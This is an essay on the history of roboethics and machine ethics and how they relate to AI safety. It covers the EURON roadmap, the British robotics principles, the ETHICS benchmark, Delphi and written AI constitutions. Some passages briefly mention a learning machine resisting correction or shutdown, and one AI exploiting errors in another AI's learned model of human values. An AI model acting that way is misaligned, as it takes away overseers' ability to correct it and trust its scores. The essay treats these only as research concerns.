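The roadmap is about "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users". Its contributors knew of papers on giving moral values to robots but set that subject aside. They looked about ten years ahead and considered it premature to discuss whether robots might have consciousness, free will or rights.

The Andersons' reminder robot, which let a relative watch an old woman over the internet, shows why this distinction matters. An ethics built into the robot would determine when it switches the camera off. An ethics for people would cover whether the company should have fitted the camera, whether anyone had told the woman about it, and who is responsible for the harm if a stranger gets hold of the pictures. Neither can replace the other, because a company could deceive its customers while selling them a robot with excellent principles, and a scrupulous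 company's robot could still meet a situation that nobody had planned for.

Veruggio and his colleagues gave two reasons for putting the ethics of people before the ethics of robots. First, they thought the matter was urgent, because they worried about armies using robots against people who had no such technology, terrorists with robots, and implants in the human body. Second, they thought it "absolutely clear" that nobody could put an artificial ethics into robots' control systems until roboethics had taken root in society. They didn't argue for this, but presumably they meant that engineers who have never thought about ethics will choose a robot's principles badly, and most machine ethicists could have agreed with that.

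The roadmap describes four views of what a robot is without choosing between them. One is that robots are only machines and will never have more autonomy than their designers give them. Another, associated with José Galván, is that robots have an ethical dimension because all technology extends human powers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi held that an artificial agent can do good or evil, and so count as a moral agent, without having a mind. Hall, whose essay "Ethics for Machines" is in the bibliography, expected robots to become a new species with better morals than people.

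The roadmap includes Asimov's laws in full, followed by questions about whether they could really become the ethics of robots, how far people can embody ethics in a robot, and whether doing so conflicts with making robots more autonomous. One question refers to the need "to implement Roboethics in robots", which uses the word in the sense that the roadmap's target excludes. Veruggio's conference paper of the same year, also called *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, has a more careful version of that question, about implementing "an ethics". The roadmap's wording gives some excuse to people who later confused the two fields.

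### Eight kinds of robot

Most of the roadmap surveys robots by type. For each type, the contributors list benefits, problems and recommendations, usually in a line or two apiece.

| Kind of robot | Problems, among others | Recommendations, among others |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, criminals taking control, emotional attachment, lost jobs | Limits on autonomy, black boxes, serial numbers |
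| Industrial robots | Lost jobs, breakdowns | Retraining and welfare for workers |
| Household robots and intelligent homes | Loss of privacy, unpredictability that comes from learning, unclear liability | New safety standards, attention to the mental health of lonely people in robots' care |
| Networked robots | Essential services that depend on complex systems, hackers, unpredictable teams | New international standards for tolerating faults |
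| Outdoor robots | Overexploitation of the planet, conversion of civilian robots into weapons | Research on the effects on nature |
| Medical robots | Fatal breakdowns during surgery, cost | A joint committee with bioethicists, high reliability |
| Military robots | Inability to cope with a battlefield, unpredictability, unclear liability | Public debate, working groups on international rules |
| Educational and entertainment robots | Children who confuse the real and the artificial, attachment to sexual robots | Checks by psychologists and consumer organisations |

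The roadmap's thirteen principles for roboethics, among them human dignity, privacy and informed consent, are meant for the people who design, make and use robots. The contributors proposed no principles for a robot to follow, so the charge of naive rule-writing does not apply to them. Shulman and his colleagues used Veruggio's conference paper differently, as an example of the assumption that artificial moral agents can't alter their own design. The nearest view in the roadmap is that robots never exceed the autonomy their designers gave them, but that is only one of the four views. Elsewhere the contributors expected robots to develop a good deal of their intelligence themselves.

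A fairer complaint is that the recommendations are thin, since most of them are that a committee, a profession or a school system should pay attention to something.

### Robots that learn

The roadmap's chapter on humanoids is the part closest to AI safety. It begins with one of the most ambitious aims of robotics, a machine that could match or surpass human intelligence in unpredictable surroundings. The contributors then explain why such machines could be hard to control. Designers give a robot models of the world, but the robot also has to learn about its surroundings and its own behaviour, partly by trial and error, and evaluate what it has done. It may therefore act in ways its designers didn't predict. The contributors point out that none of this requires consciousness or free will.

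Veruggio (2010) wrote in *Roboethics* that learning robots expose theoretical and practical limits on people's ability to "explain, predict, and control" them, terms an alignment researcher could use today.

The roadmap's remedies for humanoids are more concrete than those for any other type of robot. Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee it will behave correctly. Robots should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box and have identification numbers like cars. Hardware and software locks should keep out people who want to misuse the robots. The contributors wanted standards committees to work out the technical and legal rules.

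The first of these recommendations anticipates the concern in "Corrigibility", the 2015 paper on machines that accept correction, but it leaves out the possibility that the machine itself may resist, which is what makes the problem hard. In the roadmap, the opponent is always a person, such as a criminal who takes over a robot, and the machine complies whenever its operators decide to limit it. The recommendation also needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which nobody supplied. If a learning robot's behaviour is unpredictable, its operators can never quite guarantee it, so they would have to restrict the robot all the time or accept some risk.

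Veruggio and his colleagues were therefore forerunners in the weak sense on human control and record-keeping, though not the first. They acknowledged borrowing the black box and the serial number from aircraft and cars. In the 1990s, Weld, Etzioni and Gordon had already produced algorithms for keeping software agents within bounds. The roadmap adds the institutions, such as standards committees and professional bodies, that would have to make manufacturers use such methods.

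Its treatment of military robots is weaker. The contributors listed as a possible benefit that robots without emotions might behave more ethically than soldiers. They also listed serious problems, including the difficulty of telling humans from robots and of assigning blame for crimes. They named military use as one reason for urgency, but they recommended debate, critical thinking among the scientists involved, and working groups on compliance with international regulations, not a ban or a requirement that a person approve each use of force. Yampolskiy later took a stricter position, preferring a drone that waits for a human decision.

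Roboethicists did better on responsibility, at least in recognizing the question. They noted that liability was unclear for household, networked and military robots, and suggested identification numbers to help trace a robot's owner. Friendly AI writers had less reason to discuss liability because they were concerned with human extinction, which would leave no one to hold responsible.

### How parallel it was

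The roadmap's bibliography includes Bostrom's 2003 paper on superintelligence, which describes a machine that makes paperclips. It also includes Joy's essay, books by Kurzweil and Danielson, and early texts by Gips, Hall and Wallach on moral machines. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, appears in a list of organisations that readers might consult. Yudkowsky, Moor, Allen and the Andersons are absent.

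The people at Genoa, or at least whoever compiled the references, had come across the worry about superintelligence, but it barely appears in the text. The introduction lists "Could robots be dangerous for humankind?" among the questions the public already asked, and the military chapter includes a request that scientists watch for "potential threats to humankind". The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had sorted the roboticists at Sanremo into those with no interest in ethics, those with short-term concerns and those with long-term ones. Her example of a long-term concern is the gap between rich and poor countries.

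"Parallel effort" is accurate about the dates and the lack of exchange, but it exaggerates the similarity between roboethics and Friendly AI. Both groups expected machines to surprise their makers, but Yudkowsky wanted to know how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself, which nobody at Genoa discussed. Roboethics is much more like parts of present-day AI safety in the wide sense, where people work on incident records, standards and misuse as well as machines' goals.

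### "Robo-ethics" as another name for machine ethics

Muehlhauser's 2011 draft, *What is the history of the Friendly AI concept*, gives "robo-ethics" or "robot ethics" as a name for the study of machines' moral value and moral behaviour. The roadmap is the best-known document of roboethics, but its contributors had set aside both subjects, so it would fall outside the field as the draft describes it.

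He cited two works for the name, neither by Veruggio. One, "Capurro et al. 2006", is probably the December 2006 issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics*, which contains Asaro's paper on the different meanings of "ethics in robotics". The same issue appears to contain *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), which defines the subject as the applied ethics that should inspire the design, manufacture and use of robots.

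Wallach did the same as the Friendly AI writers in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, his editorial for the magazine issue that included Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The editorial lists Machine Ethics, Friendly AI and Roboethics among the names of one new field, which looks into building robots that make moral decisions. He was introducing general readers to a subject they had never heard of, so a list of near-synonyms was a reasonable shortcut. Such a list does more harm in a history, because readers rely on histories to learn who worked on what.

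Merging roboethics with machine ethics leaves out the people responsible for robots. In a history of attempts to make machines behave well, every failure is a failure of the machine or its programming. The roadmap's contributors worried as much about companies that put unsafe products into homes, governments that arm robots, and owners who can't be traced. They also thought humanoids might be used to control people, well before any robot had a will of its own. Readers told that roboethics is another word for machine ethics will not look for these concerns, and may conclude that nobody in 2006 had them.

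### The British principles

A British group went a step further than the roadmap's list of principles and wrote out rules, again for people. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which fund research in Britain, held a retreat on robotics. The participants came from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, and they put their rules online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprinted them with the original commentary. In short:

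1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable people, and anyone should be able to see that a robot is a machine.
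5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The first three principles cover the same subjects as Asimov's laws, in the same order (harm, obedience and self-protection), but turn them into duties for people. Boden and colleagues argued that a robot can't know every way a person might come to harm, and that even people get confused about what instructions mean. They also pointed out that Asimov's stories show robots could always find loopholes. Most importantly, they argued, Asimov's laws address robots, when any law should address the people who make and use them. Muehlhauser and Helm published some of the same objections to simple rules a year later.

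According to the commentary, the group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build self-defence into a robot, so under its rules a robot could not give a thief an electric shock. The fourth rule was the hardest to word. The group had in mind a toy whose owner grows attached to it and whose manufacturer then claims it has needs that cost money. For the fifth rule, the group suggested a public register like the one for British cars.

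The roadmap's contributors had left open whether robots could be moral agents, but the British group rejected the idea. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped to write the rules, explains why in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She reports striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral danger lay in the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them. Companies and governments could exploit this by presenting the robot as the responsible party. On this view, calling a machine an artificial moral agent can do harm, because it lets the people behind the machine shift the blame onto it. Susan Anderson could have answered that a machine's ability to justify its actions doesn't excuse anyone, and machine ethicists would give up little by accepting the fifth rule.

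The rules establish who is responsible for a robot but give less guidance on how to make it behave well. The commentary on safety compares robots to household appliances and toys, and relies on existing standards and software tests to remove the bugs. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner but less so for the learning machines that worried Veruggio. It assumes that designers can test a machine in conditions much like those it will work in, an assumption that Shulman and his colleagues thought would fail for a superintelligence. The group did mention off-switches, but as a way of respecting a patient's privacy and right to refuse treatment.

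### Who remembers this work

The British principles have one documented link to AI safety. Boden and colleagues report that an influential paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), cited them. The paper grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI and was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The citation shows that people at the centre of the field knew the principles, which is more than anyone has shown for the roadmap. It is slight evidence of influence, because Russell and his co-authors' main demand was that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", while the British group made demands of people. Rice and Naik's timeline has a row for Blay Whitby, who also co-wrote the principles, but it is for his 1996 book.

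Writers on the ethics and regulation of robots have paid more attention to the principles. The British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* places them after the "three laws of responsible robotics" that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009. A general online history of information also has an entry on them, *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots*. None of these lists and chronologies amounts to a history of AI governance, and they tend to include documents that state principles. Compilers could easily pass over the roadmap, because its principles are a bare list of headings inside a long survey and its contributors disclaimed the authority to issue a declaration.

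Roboticists still mention roboethics. A recent paper on responsible robotics, for example, mentions the coining of the term and the EURON roadmap before setting out its own programme. IIIA-CSIC's summary of that paper, *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, calls for independent checks before a robot goes into use and clear accountability when someone modifies it after its release. It lists making "explainability" a practical requirement for physical robots as one urgent need, and a system for reporting irresponsible incidents as one medium-term goal. The Genoa group asked for something similar in 2006, a black box in every humanoid.

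## Attempts to bring machine ethics back into AI safety

Roboticists kept roboethics alive among themselves, but machine ethics turned up again in the neighbouring field. From about 2020, people working on AI safety began to use its name, its questions and some of its methods. Their attempts are easy to confuse with one another:

- A historical claim holds that the machine ethicists of the 2000s were already doing AI safety, or part of it.
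- Reuse of the name means calling a branch of present-day safety research "machine ethics", whatever the researcher thinks of the old papers.
- A return to the method means giving machines moral principles, or training them on moral judgements, without using the name.

Some attempts to bring back machine ethics make a claim about its history, while others only reuse its name or return to its method. People may reuse the name without having read Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, or return to the method thinking the idea is new.

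### What the machine ethicists claim for themselves

Neither Wallach nor the Andersons seem to have made the historical claim in the long retrospective interviews they gave in 2021, even though machine ethicists have the most to gain from it.

In Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach describes *Moral Machines* as a map of a new field and perhaps one of the first books to look comprehensively at how people make moral decisions. He repeats his view that reasoning alone is not enough, and says a machine without consciousness could get simple cases right but might not notice that a harder case raised a moral question.

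He talks about AI ethics rather than AI safety, and his main worries are inequality, autonomous weapons, and a technical elite that asks the public to trust systems only it understands. He takes the prospect of machines smarter than people seriously but thinks it less pressing than global warming or the distribution of wealth. He also says that a system is unacceptable if people can't understand or control what it does, and that the people who deploy it must be accountable. These requirements belong to AI safety in the broad sense, though they are closer to the roboethicists' concerns than to the subject of *Moral Machines*.

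*Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is a discussion between the Andersons and the philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos. According to its abstract, the Andersons "conceived and introduced" the machine ethics research programme at the turn of the century, which is generous given Danielson's 1992 book and the "Prolegomena" of 2000. The reference list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky on complex values, Nate Soares on value learning and Yampolskiy's attack on machine ethics. Few texts from machine ethics or AI safety in the 2000s had such a mixed bibliography, though the list doesn't show which of the four participants brought in the safety literature.

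Wallach came closer to the historical claim in a chapter with Shannon Vallor, "Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue" (2020). They treat value alignment as a recent but insufficient approach to the problem machine ethicists had been working on. Roughly, they argue that a machine people can trust in open-ended social situations would need something like virtue, a settled disposition to notice what matters and respond well. Their claim that the two fields share a problem repeats the forerunner argument and has the same limits.

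### The ETHICS dataset

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher then at Berkeley who later founded the Center for AI Safety, has probably done more than anyone else to bring the name "machine ethics" back into use. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) measured how well language models predict ordinary moral judgements. They cited Moor's 2006 article for the term and reported that some people thought the subject was important but out of reach for the machine learning of the day. They wanted to show that researchers could make progress on it immediately.

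The ETHICS dataset has about 134,000 examples in five parts. Four are based on theories or traditions in moral philosophy, and the fifth on everyday intuition.

| Part | What the model judges | Illustration | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Red hair should not affect a hiring decision | About 27,000 |
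| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | Eric holds the lift for a running man: "polite" fits, "rude" doesn't | About 38,000 |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | Asked to walk the dog, someone objects that the neighbours don't walk theirs | About 25,000 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Eating a sour apple beats eating a detergent pod | About 23,000 |
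| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | Taking cash from a wallet in the street, as opposed to a stray penny | About 22,000 |

Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately left out dilemmas. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the team threw out those with low agreement. The longer commonsense stories came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team kept only stories with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement.

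The Andersons had also kept to cases with agreed answers when they trained MedEthEx, and both teams drew on Ross's duties. But MedEthEx learned from bioethicists and produced a principle that a person could read, whereas Hendrycks and his colleagues relied on crowd workers and produced no such principle. They show little influence from the machine ethics of the 2000s, citing Moor but not the "Prolegomena" or any of the Andersons' programs.

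The team trained every model except GPT-3 on a set of examples and then tested all the models on new ones. GPT-3, by far the largest model, was given only a few examples in its instructions. The team also made a "hard" test by filtering out examples that models could solve from superficial cues. The table shows the percentage each model got right on the ordinary test and, after the slash, on the hard one.

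| Model | Justice | Commonsense | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.3 / 6.3 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| Averaging word meanings | 10.3 / 6.6 | 62.9 / 44.0 | 33.5 / 22.2 |
| GPT-3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 39.3 / 32.3 |
| BERT-base | 26.0 / 7.6 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 51.6 / 24.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7 / 38.0 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 68.0 / 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.9 / 38.2 | 85.1 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

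The justice scores understate how often the models judge single items correctly, because a model gets credit only if it judges every item in a group of related ones correctly. Random guessing gets all four items in a group right with probability $(1/2)^4$, or about 6.3 per cent. If ALBERT's errors were independent, its score of 59.9 per cent would mean that it judged about 88 per cent of single items correctly.

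For the utilitarian part, a model learned a function $U$ that gives each situation a number. If people rank situation $s_1$ as more pleasant than $s_2$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1)-U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which is small when $U(s_1)$ is well above $U(s_2)$ and large when the order is wrong. The Andersons' Jeremy got its pleasure scores from the user, whereas this model worked them out from a description.

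Some of the results were absurd. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. Winning \$100,000 scored 15.2, and winning \$101,000 scored 14.9. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth above the narrator having a severe car accident. The paper reports these failures, and the last clearly illustrates Muehlhauser and Helm's argument about powerful optimisers.

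The models were also poor at telling disputed cases from clear ones. The team tested them on about 1,000 stories that had split the forum's voters. On a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 is perfect, the best model scored 69 and the other two 58 and 56. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like the Andersons, wants machines to stay out of disputed matters, since a machine must recognise such matters to avoid them. The labels were also less universal than the title implies, as Indian annotators matched them on 93.9 per cent of the ordinary commonsense test.

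### After ETHICS

Those scores come from models that are now several generations old, and developers of current systems seldom report results on ETHICS. Other researchers reworked it. *EALM* (2023), for example, describes merging its parts into a single set of questions and answers because the original structure was awkward for models. Hendrycks and others moved from testing models' judgements of stories to testing how models act. Their "Jiminy Cricket" environments (2021) are text adventure games with moral labels on the actions, in which a separate model trained on moral judgements can act as an artificial conscience and steer a player away from wanton harm. MACHIAVELLI (2023) is similar but uses a much larger set of interactive stories.

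There was good reason for the change, because a high score on ETHICS shows that a model can predict what people will call wrong, not that it will act accordingly. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that sociopaths can have moral awareness without any inclination to act on it. The ability to predict moral judgments also tends to improve with general ability. Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others found in "Safetywashing" (2024) that scores on several supposed safety tests, including ETHICS, largely tracked how capable a model was. Such a test can't show that a developer has made a system safer, even if the knowledge it measures is useful.

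### Machine ethics as a branch of safety research

Hendrycks meanwhile began to treat machine ethics, previously the subject of one dataset, as a main division of the field. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a large share of safety research could fall under AI security, transparency or machine ethics, which they define as creating artificial agents that behave ethically, "such as by not causing wanton harm". In his course slides, *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks also interpreted other alignment work as ethics, linking work on making models averse to power with equality and human autonomy, and work on making them honest with not lying.

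Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, go furthest and call machine ethics "an alternative formulation of Alignment". They were writing on the Effective Altruism Forum for readers who cared about extinction, and explained why those readers should also care about moral decision-making:

1. A strong AI with a badly specified objective may behave unethically, and if it is powerful enough the result could be an existential catastrophe.
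2. Somebody therefore has to give it better objectives.
3. People's preferences about particular tasks, such as which summary of a book they like, are a poor source. They may stop being relevant if the world changes drastically.
4. The things that moral philosophers discuss, such as wellbeing, impartiality, knowledge and friendship, are more likely to stay relevant, and thinkers have tested them for longer.
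5. Safety researchers should therefore teach machines to represent these values and act on them.

Woodside and Hendrycks had another reason for avoiding task preferences. People prefer cleverer models, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences may mostly make it cleverer, which they wanted safety research to avoid.

The step from task preferences to moral theory is the weak one, because Muehlhauser and Helm expected moral theories to go wrong under extreme conditions. Woodside and Hendrycks tried to reduce this danger with a "moral parliament", in which several theories and the views of different people all influence what a machine does. A machine with no single theory to maximise would be harder to push to an extreme, and unsure members of the parliament could ask people for help. Woodside and Hendrycks admitted that the idea needs much more philosophical and technical work.

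Hendrycks and Mazeika also accepted the premise about powerful optimisers. They expected that one AI might try to get high scores from another that had learned a model of human values, and would exploit any errors in that model. They wanted researchers to make the model robust against such attacks. Machine ethicists in the 2000s had hardly considered this problem, so the branch of research that Hendrycks named machine ethics addressed one of the main objections to the earlier field.

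He also had a strategic motive. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, he wrote that he would rather win over the machine-learning community with interesting problems than with "alignment philosophy arguments". A labelled dataset on machine ethics is the sort of problem he meant. It is less clear whether the name "machine ethics" helps. Hendrycks and Woodside list the objection that associating alignment with ethics will intimidate technical researchers. They also list the worries that too few of these researchers have studied normative ethics, that ethics is too unsettled to leave to a machine, and that moral machines could reduce people's autonomy. They didn't agree with every objection.

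Unlike some work that revives the name "machine ethics", *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, treats the subject as narrower than alignment. Alignment concerns human preferences in general, including morally neutral ones such as wanting a task done a certain way, while machine ethics concerns only moral values. This is the better account, because a model that ignores an instruction and writes a report in the wrong format is slightly misaligned but has hardly done anything unethical. The survey draws its account of machine ethics from reviews published between 2018 and 2020, so its readers get the work of the 2000s second-hand.

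### Petersen on learning final goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen returned to the question of machine ethics without using the name. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he tried to show, using premises that Bostrom accepted, that a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom thought.

He starts with Bostrom's machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and asks what exactly its goal is. He asks whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long, simulated, or so flimsy that they snap at once, and whether paperclips still count if there is no paper left to clip. Programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, so a machine with a goal of any complexity has to learn the details of that goal.

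Petersen then raises what he calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything.

His solution comes from specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in filling in the details of vague aims. A reasoner tries to make its beliefs and possible goals cohere, with all of them open to revision. Coherence is too formal a standard to be a goal itself.

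Petersen then moves from coherence to ethics, using Derek Parfit's example of someone who cares about all their future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street pointed out that such a person would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, then have to hire thugs to drag their future self to it, since that self will object when the day comes. Coherent planning therefore involves cooperating with one's future selves. Petersen argues that a program, because it can be copied, will see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. By the same reasoning, it will see its human designers as predecessors and take what they wanted into account when it works out its own goal. Since the designers got their aims from others, the machine ends up looking for coherence among everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly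 ethical reasoning and is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one backwards in time, from the machine to its makers. To achieve its goals, a machine needs its successors to share them, but it has no similar need to share its makers' goals. Many people who know that natural selection shaped their desires around reproduction use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen also mentions that Allan Gibbard objected to a related argument on the grounds that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes that beliefs about personal identity will rule this out, but they do so only if the machine regards others' goals as continuous with its own.

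Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and said he would have put it higher before he read Bostrom. He excluded machines with simple, exactly specified goals, because they would not need to learn their goals. He acknowledged that this was hardly a triumph, and agreed with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

He mostly cites moral philosophers, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky. He does not cite Moor, the Andersons, or Wallach and Allen, although he had a chapter in *Robot Ethics*, the collection that contained Wallach and Allen's reply to the Friendly AI group. His reference list gives the full name of Iva Smit as an editor of the 2003 volume with Bostrom's paperclip paper, which settles a small point about the early contacts between the fields.

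### Delphi

Delphi came nearer to what the machine ethicists had tried to build. Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in October 2021. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people, some of them taken from ETHICS. A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a verdict. For example, it classed helping a friend as good, but not helping a friend spread fake news. Human checkers approved up to 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3 when prompted without examples.

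Delphi shows how easily a project can move from one kind of attempt to another. The first version of the paper, "Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms", reused the field's name. Later versions dropped "machine ethics" from the title, and the 2025 journal version calls the work an experiment in machine moral judgement. The method stayed the same. The team described it as bottom-up, Wallach and Allen's term, but took their theoretical model from an early paper by Rawls on deriving principles from the judgements of competent people.

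Visitors to the public website soon found bad answers, such as Delphi's approval of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised a deeper objection in "A Word on Machine Ethics", a reply to the paper. They argued that a model that averages crowd workers' judgements can describe what those people think, but its one-line verdicts look like rulings on what is right. Jiang's team answered that they wanted to study what machines could learn about morality and never meant people to take moral advice from Delphi. They added that such a system also needs some top-down constraints, as Wallach and Allen had concluded in 2009.

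### Moral competence and written values

Recent tests assess how a model reaches its verdicts more than the verdicts themselves. MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts in moral philosophy, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected or weighs a particular trade-off. Chiu and colleagues found that results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well a model did. On ETHICS, by contrast, much of the improvement came with general ability. The difference suggests that tests of reasoning may measure something that agreement with labels does not.

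In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. One obstacle is what they call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has seen without doing any. Susan Anderson had made a related demand, that a machine be able to justify its actions by a principle. Her test is easier for a language model to pass than one would have expected from the programs of the 2000s, including her own, because the model can produce a fluent justification that may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

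Companies have also returned to writing principles down. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method (2022), a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and is then trained on the results. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long prose constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document mostly favours good judgement over strict rules and gives reasons for its guidance, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts more weight on whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

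Wallach and Allen would recognise the constitution as a hybrid approach, in which a learning system has to interpret stated principles. Its stated aim, an agent that is good and wise in practice rather than an expert in moral theory, is also close to what Wallach and Vallor mean by virtue. The main difference is that Anthropic tells Claude to prioritise not undermining people's ability to correct AI systems, even above its other ethical values, because the training might have gone wrong without anyone noticing. This combines the machine ethicists' method with the worry behind "Corrigibility". Neither company's document has a scholarly bibliography, so neither acknowledges machine ethics.

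Some academics do connect machine ethics to AI safety. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi first posted the paper now called "Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents" in 2023. They arrange methods on a scale from top-down rules to bottom-up learning, put training on human feedback at the bottom-up end, and recommend methods in the middle. Their paper is the clearest example of the classification from the 2000s being usefully applied to current systems.

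### Whether following intent needs ethics

One objection to these attempts is that alignment doesn't need any ethics. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" (2018) that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition allows mistakes, so an AI that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believes the operator likes apples. On this view, an AI can be aligned without a theory of the good, and its makers don't have to agree on one.

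Christiano's definition of alignment deliberately leaves out whether the operator wants something good. A machine that obeyed a thief would satisfy it, and Christiano could reply that people already have laws and institutions for dealing with thieves. Leaving bad operators to those institutions makes the technical problem smaller, which is an advantage when the alternative is to settle moral philosophy first.

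But a machine needs some moral knowledge to work out what people want. Most people who ask an assistant to get them a table at a full restaurant don't want it to threaten the manager, but they wouldn't think to say so. Hendrycks and colleagues made this argument in 2020, suggesting that a model of what people find pleasant could help a machine interpret imprecise commands. Petersen's questions about paperclips suggest the same. Christiano can accept all of this, since it shows only that an aligned machine should understand its operator's moral views, not that it should care about morality for its own sake.

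The objection is weaker when people's wishes conflict. A machine that acts for one person affects others, and a company that serves millions of users has to decide which of their instructions to refuse. "Do what the operator wants" doesn't settle these conflicts, so either the machine or the makers who set its rules must make a moral choice. Christiano's definition is best understood as limiting what he meant by alignment, not as an argument that the work outside it is unnecessary.

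### Whether anyone needs moral machines

In "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued against the goal of building moral machines. They found none of the usual reasons for it good enough: that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public needs to be able to trust robots, that they could prevent immoral use, that they might reason about morality better than people, and that building them would teach people about morality. They argued that many machines can hurt people, and that the usual remedy is to make them safe, which takes no moral reasoning. A robot may also work in a morally sensitive place, such as a hospital, without anyone giving it a moral role there.

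They noted that the subject was attracting funding, some of it from Elon Musk. They put the burden of proof on machine ethicists and argued that nobody should continue developing artificial moral agents for sale until someone gave good reasons for doing so.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan answered critics of moral machines in "Making Moral Machines" (2021). They concluded that there are strong reasons to continue developing these machines responsibly. They objected to arguing for or against them as a whole, because the case depends on which moral abilities a machine has, where it works and what it is for. A vacuum cleaner needs no moral abilities, but a machine that talks to people in distress, or has to decide how hard to press a patient, may need some.

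The Andersons' reminder robot partly supports Formosa and Ryan. It was paternalistic and breached privacy but injured nobody, so an engineer who checked it only for physical safety would have passed it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that its designers should have removed these faults themselves, but this works much less well for a language model that receives requests its designers did not anticipate.

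The demand that commercial development should wait is also out of date. Companies now sell systems that give moral advice and refuse some requests because they would hurt someone, though people still disagree about whether these systems are moral agents. When such a system gives bad advice or wrongly refuses to help, the company can blame the machine, as Bryson feared.
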